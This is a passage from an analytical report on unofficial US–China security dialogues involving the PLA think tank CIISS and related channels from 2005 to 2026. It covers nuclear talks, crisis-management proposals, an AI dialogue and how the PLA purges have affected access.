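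Pacific Forum's *Chinese Participants* (2024), which covers the November 2013 round, again lists Hu under the institute name with the extra "and". Pacific Forum's *8th U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2014) lists his employer in June 2014 as the "China Institute for International Studies", which could mean either CIISS or the Foreign Ministry's institute.

Hu's attendance is weak evidence that CIISS itself took part in the talks, because he also worked for the arms control association. The Carnegie Endowment's *Hu Yumin* page names only the association, and the dialogue's lists for February 2015 and June 2016 identify him as the association's deputy secretary-general. He may always have been invited in that role. Gong's attendance is better evidence, since a vice-chairman could hardly attend without representing the institute to some degree, but the meeting he attended lasted one day and was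 about space.

The lists for August 2005, February 2015, June 2016 and August 2017 include no one under CIISS's name. Neither does Pacific Forum's *9th U.S.-China Strategic Dialogue* (2015), which covers the September 2015 meeting in Hawaii. These nine nuclear meetings, from 2005 to 2017, are fewer than half of those in the series, so CIISS staff may have attended others. Published lists can also be incomplete. The November 2013 list ends with a note that representatives of the Second Artillery and three other state and military bodies were also present, but it doesn't name them.

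## 2020 to 2026: the Stimson Center's meeting at CIISS and the other channels that reopened

The pandemic cut off most of the contacts that had survived 2019. Saunders and Ha (2025) found in *China's Military Diplomacy* that the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries fell by 75 per cent during the COVID-19 years. Senior officers mostly met foreigners by video or telephone, and Chinese warships made no foreign port calls between March 2020 and November 2022.

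Unofficial talks moved online too. In September 2020 CGSR, a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, held a virtual workshop with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, where a dozen experts from each country reviewed two decades of nuclear dialogue. In May 2021 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and CFISS resumed their security dialogue by video. They had last met for part of a day in Shanghai in 2017. Each side brought 15 people, and both agreed that meeting in person was much more productive. They agreed on this again after a second virtual round in October 2023.

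The two governments' regular defence policy talks lapsed after September 2021 and resumed only in January 2024, two months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military communication. Much of the official military channel was therefore still closed when Americans visited CIISS in September 2023.

### The September 2023 meeting at CIISS

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, arranged meetings late that month at CIISS and at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, a Beijing institute that is also part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The Stimson Center's (2023) readout, published on 7 November, seems to be the only public account of either meeting.

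Lanxin Xiang, a distinguished fellow at Stimson, helped assemble both dialogues and brought in the Chinese participants. Access may therefore have depended more on Xiang's contacts than on any standing arrangement with CIISS.

Stimson described the people at CIISS as "high-level military representatives" but gave no names or numbers. It did list some of the Chinese participants by their old jobs, without separating the two meetings:

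- a director of the navy's armament department
- a director of the PLA's "Cyber-command Department"
- defence attachés to the United States, Russia and Ethiopia
- a deputy director of the Politburo's foreign affairs office
- a head of the international economic bureau of the party's financial commission

The officers and attachés presumably went to CIISS and the finance official to the economics institute. All of them had left the posts listed, so the CIISS meeting looks like Track II, although serving officers could have attended without appearing on the list. Since the 1990s, Americans had usually met former attachés at CIISS. Former heads of naval armament and cyber operations would have been more unusual, but nothing in the readout suggests that they discussed their old work.

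Stimson clearly linked two subjects to the session at CIISS. The first was participants' worry that anti-China sentiment was becoming institutionalised in Washington "and vice versa". They saw this in the two countries' military strategies, each of which treated the other country as a major challenge. Stimson attributed this view to "participants" in general, so it is unclear whether any Chinese officer admitted that Beijing had the same problem.

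The second subject was Taiwan. Chinese representatives said they were concerned that the United States was moving away from its "One China" policy, under which it recognises Beijing as China's government and has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. Chinese officials made the same complaint in public throughout this period, so the Americans probably learned little from it. Some participants were increasingly worried about Taiwan and wanted a consistent approach to it.

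It is less clear which meeting discussed the war in Ukraine. Directly after the passage on CIISS, Stimson wrote that "the meeting" had covered the war and that Chinese representatives were deeply concerned about escalation. It probably meant the meeting at CIISS, but the same paragraph opens with European participants complaining about American protectionism, which would fit the economics institute better. Stimson also recorded appreciation for Washington's "measured approach" to the war without saying who expressed it. The remark was worth hearing if it came from retired Chinese officers, because Beijing's public line was much more critical of American policy, but it is no evidence of the PLA's views if it came from the Europeans.

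Other remarks in the readout are not tied to a specific meeting, including a shared worry about the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Ukraine and discussion of sanctions, the dollar and the Chinese economy. Participants at the economics institute made the only proposal for more dialogue. They wanted to increase the number of dialogue formats, many of which had closed during the pandemic.

Stimson's readout contains no proposal on crisis management or incidents at sea from the CIISS session. Someone may still have made one, since the readout covers two meetings in a few paragraphs and accounts of closed meetings often omit the most sensitive parts. But Stimson organised the meetings and had an interest in presenting them as worthwhile, so it had good reason to mention a concrete idea. CIISS does not seem to have published its own account, which could be used to check Stimson's.

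### The retired generals' dialogue with CAIFC

Two months later Stimson returned to Beijing, this time hosted by the China Association for International Friendly Contact (CAIFC). Four recently retired three- and four-star American generals met five Chinese counterparts over three days, according to the Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024). It was the twelfth round of a series once known as the Sanya Initiative, and the first that Stimson organised. The EastWest Institute had run the American side from 2008 until Stimson took over in 2020.

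Stimson called the dialogue a "useful channel of communication" between retired military leaders but listed no topics beyond "critical issues of mutual concern". Earlier rounds had covered North Korea, maritime disputes in the South and East China Seas, China's military reforms and counterterrorism, according to Stimson's project page. There is no public evidence that the generals discussed the maritime disputes again in 2023, though they may well have.

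Outsiders therefore know more about what people said at the CIISS meeting, but more about who attended the CAIFC meeting. Stimson's praise for the second meeting is no more independent than its praise for the first. The generals' dialogue had two clear advantages as a way to reach the Chinese military. It had met eleven times before, and it had sometimes given participants access to serving commanders. The Stimson Center reported at the time that the group met General Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, during one earlier round. Stimson's account of the visit to CIISS mentions no comparable meeting.

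### American visits since 2023

There seems to be no published account of an American delegation visiting CIISS in the three years from Stimson's meeting to September 2026. Some delegations may have visited without announcing it, but several American groups that might have been expected at CIISS publicised visits to Tsinghua CISS, a university centre with similar initials.

Stimson sent a group to Tsinghua on 9 September 2024 to discuss north-east Asia. According to Tsinghua CISS (2024), its members included Yun Sun, who directs Stimson's China programme, and Robert Manning, who works in the same part of Stimson as Xiang. On 14 October 2025 former senator Sam Nunn brought a delegation on nuclear security. CISS (2025) lists James Ellis, a former head of US Strategic Command, among its members. A delegation from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint,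 visited in spring 2026.

Americans still encounter CIISS as a conference host. On 8 May 2026, CIISS and the China Association for Military Science opened a preparatory meeting for that year's Xiangshan Forum, with more than 120 participants from over 40 countries and international organisations. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum navigator meeting tackles global hotspot issues* (Jiang, 2026) reported that scholars from American institutions were due to speak. The programme included a round table on the risks of using new technologies in war.

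American officials have begun attending the forum again. Michael Chase, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, led the US delegation in 2024. The Pentagon's principal director for China led it in September 2026, according to *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. David Finkelstein, a veteran American specialist on the PLA, discussed US–China relations on stage with a former Chinese ambassador to Washington. CIISS has long co-sponsored the forum, but these visits are not evidence of private talks with CIISS staff.

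### Nuclear talks and the National Committee's dialogue

The nuclear dialogue that had stalled in 2019 met again in Shanghai in March 2024, its first in-person session since the pandemic. Liu Chong of CICIR, the civilian intelligence think tank, took part and wrote the best account of the Chinese side in a Chinese magazine that September. Thomas published an English translation in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu's main impression was that earlier points of agreement between the two sides were weakening.

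The clearest example was "mutual vulnerability", each country's exposure to the other's retaliation. Liu wrote that in earlier rounds, American scholars had said the United States could live with being vulnerable to China, though it would not announce this. In Shanghai, however, a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept Chinese retaliation with a few warheads, but not an "existential threat" from dozens or hundreds.

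Liu thought this limit made little sense if Washington had no plans to strike first. A larger Chinese arsenal would make an American first strike less tempting and, in Liu's view, would not make a Chinese one more likely. Chinese scholars therefore saw an American refusal to accept such an arsenal as a sign that the United States wanted to be able to threaten China in a crisis. The argument is coherent, but it leaves out a common American fear that a China safe from nuclear attack might take more risks with its conventional forces, above all over Taiwan.

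The two sides also disagreed about what arms control is for. Some of the Americans said that China could not keep modernising its forces while avoiding negotiations. The Chinese answered that their arsenal was far smaller and that arms control could reduce the risk of war without reducing the number of weapons.

Liu's article is one participant's view and paraphrases the Americans, but it shows which arguments had changed since the earlier rounds and why the Chinese objected. Stimson's readout from CIISS has nothing as specific. The unofficial talks mattered more than usual when the article appeared, because China had suspended official arms control talks that July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

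Other organisations have since hosted talks on nuclear risks. The Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British mediation group, held a dialogue in Beijing in December 2025 on deterrence and crisis prevention, according to its sponsor, CUSEF (2025). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American organisation that Nunn co-founded, held a workshop with Chinese experts in 2025 on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. The workshop summary, NTI (2026), lists points that the participants agreed on, which is rare for such meetings.

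The National Committee's dialogue with CFISS is the closest example of what a regular CIISS dialogue might look like. CFISS also has links to military intelligence, and the organisers invite many of the same people each time to build trust. In March 2024 ten Americans and eight Chinese met in Honolulu. They spent an afternoon with Admiral John Aquilino and other leaders of US Indo-Pacific Command, and the consensus afterwards was that the round was among the most open in the series.

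The fifteenth round took place in Guiyang, in south-west China, from 20 to 22 October 2025. Eleven Americans and fourteen Chinese discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea, cybersecurity, maritime security and relations between the two militaries. Neither American co-chair could travel, so Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, led the American group. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations said the main aim was to find lasting principles and mechanisms for managing competition and preventing crises, but it did not say what the participants proposed.

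The timing helped make the round useful. Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu received the Americans a week before Donald Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea on 30 October. The delegation could therefore report fresh impressions from Beijing before the summit, although there is no public evidence that it affected what the leaders said.

### Artificial intelligence

Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held a Track II dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and security since October 2019. More than 30 people attended its thirteenth round in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, where they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". They also worked through scenarios involving non-state groups and AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025).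 A fourteenth round followed in Munich in February 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest rather than trust with keeping the unofficial talks alive. No available source shows CIISS taking part in this dialogue or any similar one with Americans, though the round table at its May 2026 conference seems to have come closest.

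### What unofficial crisis talks could produce

Michael Swaine, who co-directed a long-running crisis project with Chinese partners, sets out what such talks should aim for in *Avoiding the Abyss* (2024). He argues that existing agreements mostly deal with ships and aircraft that get too close to each other, and do little to prepare the political and military leaders who would have to handle the resulting crisis.

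Swaine first proposes voluntary guidelines. Leaders would keep direct channels open, pursue limited aims, escalate slowly and avoid ultimatums. After an incident at sea or in the air, the two sides would follow an agreed procedure and tell each other exactly what happened, when and where, and whether anyone was hurt. A crisis manual would combine these rules with case studies and a glossary, so that neither side misjudged how serious the other's threats were meant to be.

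He also wants a few trusted officials or former officials to speak frankly and without commitment, and to explain their governments' signals during a crisis. He proposes a joint working group of former officials and scholars to run simulations and advise leaders, and links between military headquarters that are staffed around the clock. Swaine reports that participants in unofficial talks had generally accepted these measures, but that none existed officially in 2024.

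One reason is that the governments disagree about the purpose of crisis talks. American officials want to stop a crisis from turning into a war. Chinese officials suspect that safeguards against escalation would let the United States continue the activities near China that they blame for crises. They would rather discuss those activities first, along with American support for Taiwan. Swaine suggests giving prevention and management equal weight, with senior officials discussing the causes of crises while defence officials work on procedures.

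In this sense, the session at CIISS had some bearing on crises. A Chinese officer who complained there about American policy on Taiwan could reasonably have believed that he was discussing crisis prevention. But the published account records nothing beyond the complaint. Swaine's project went further than one meeting was likely to, because it continued for years, used simulations and gave participants time to draft procedures together.

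Swaine argues from more than 15 years of experience that Track II participants sometimes depart from the official line, and that these departures can reveal debates inside the other system. He is answering sceptics who think Track II is a waste of time because everyone defends their own government. Swaine has an obvious stake in the question, but Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue had also disagreed with one another in front of Americans. His argument applies less well to CIISS's 2023 meeting, since Stimson recorded no disagreement among the Chinese who attended.

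### How the purges affect access

Since 2023, corruption investigations have removed many of the PLA's most senior officers, including five of the six military members of the Central Military Commission. *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026) counted 86 meetings between senior PLA officers and foreign counterparts in 2024 and 53 in 2025. Overseas visits by senior officers fell from 43 to 18. Officers under investigation usually cannot travel or meet foreigners, so the defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, carried out most of this diplomacy.

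Four senior officers held 25 meetings with foreign counterparts on the sidelines of the Xiangshan Forum in 2024. In 2025 Dong was the only one holding such meetings, and the total fell to 13.

Saunders and King find that the deputy chief of the Joint Staff Department who handles intelligence and foreign affairs, the equivalent of Xiong Guangkai's old post, now plays a much smaller part in meetings with foreign militaries. They attribute this mainly to protocol, because foreign governments send more senior people and expect to meet officers of matching rank. They also find that the purges have reached the top of the department, to which CIISS presumably belongs. Its chief, General Liu Zhenli, fell in January 2026 together with Zhang Youxia, whom the retired American generals had once met.

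The study covers official meetings, not think tank visits, so any effect on CIISS can only be inferred. Retired officers might become more valuable to Americans when serving ones are unavailable. They might also become more careful about what they say, and those whose old colleagues have disappeared would know less about current thinking. The second possibility seems more likely, at least while the investigations continue.

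The purges have not stopped official contact with the United States, which was among the countries the PLA gave priority in 2025. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, called communication between the militaries "stronger than it has been in years", as Robson (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes*. The two sides had met in Hawaii that May under their 1998 agreement on maritime safety. In late August or early September the head of the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, held a first bilateral meeting with the American commander in the Pacific. Americans can therefore discuss incidents at sea with serving officers again. But Saunders and King do not expect the PLA's senior meetings to return to normal until China names permanent replacements for the purged commanders, probably by the party congress in autumn 2027.
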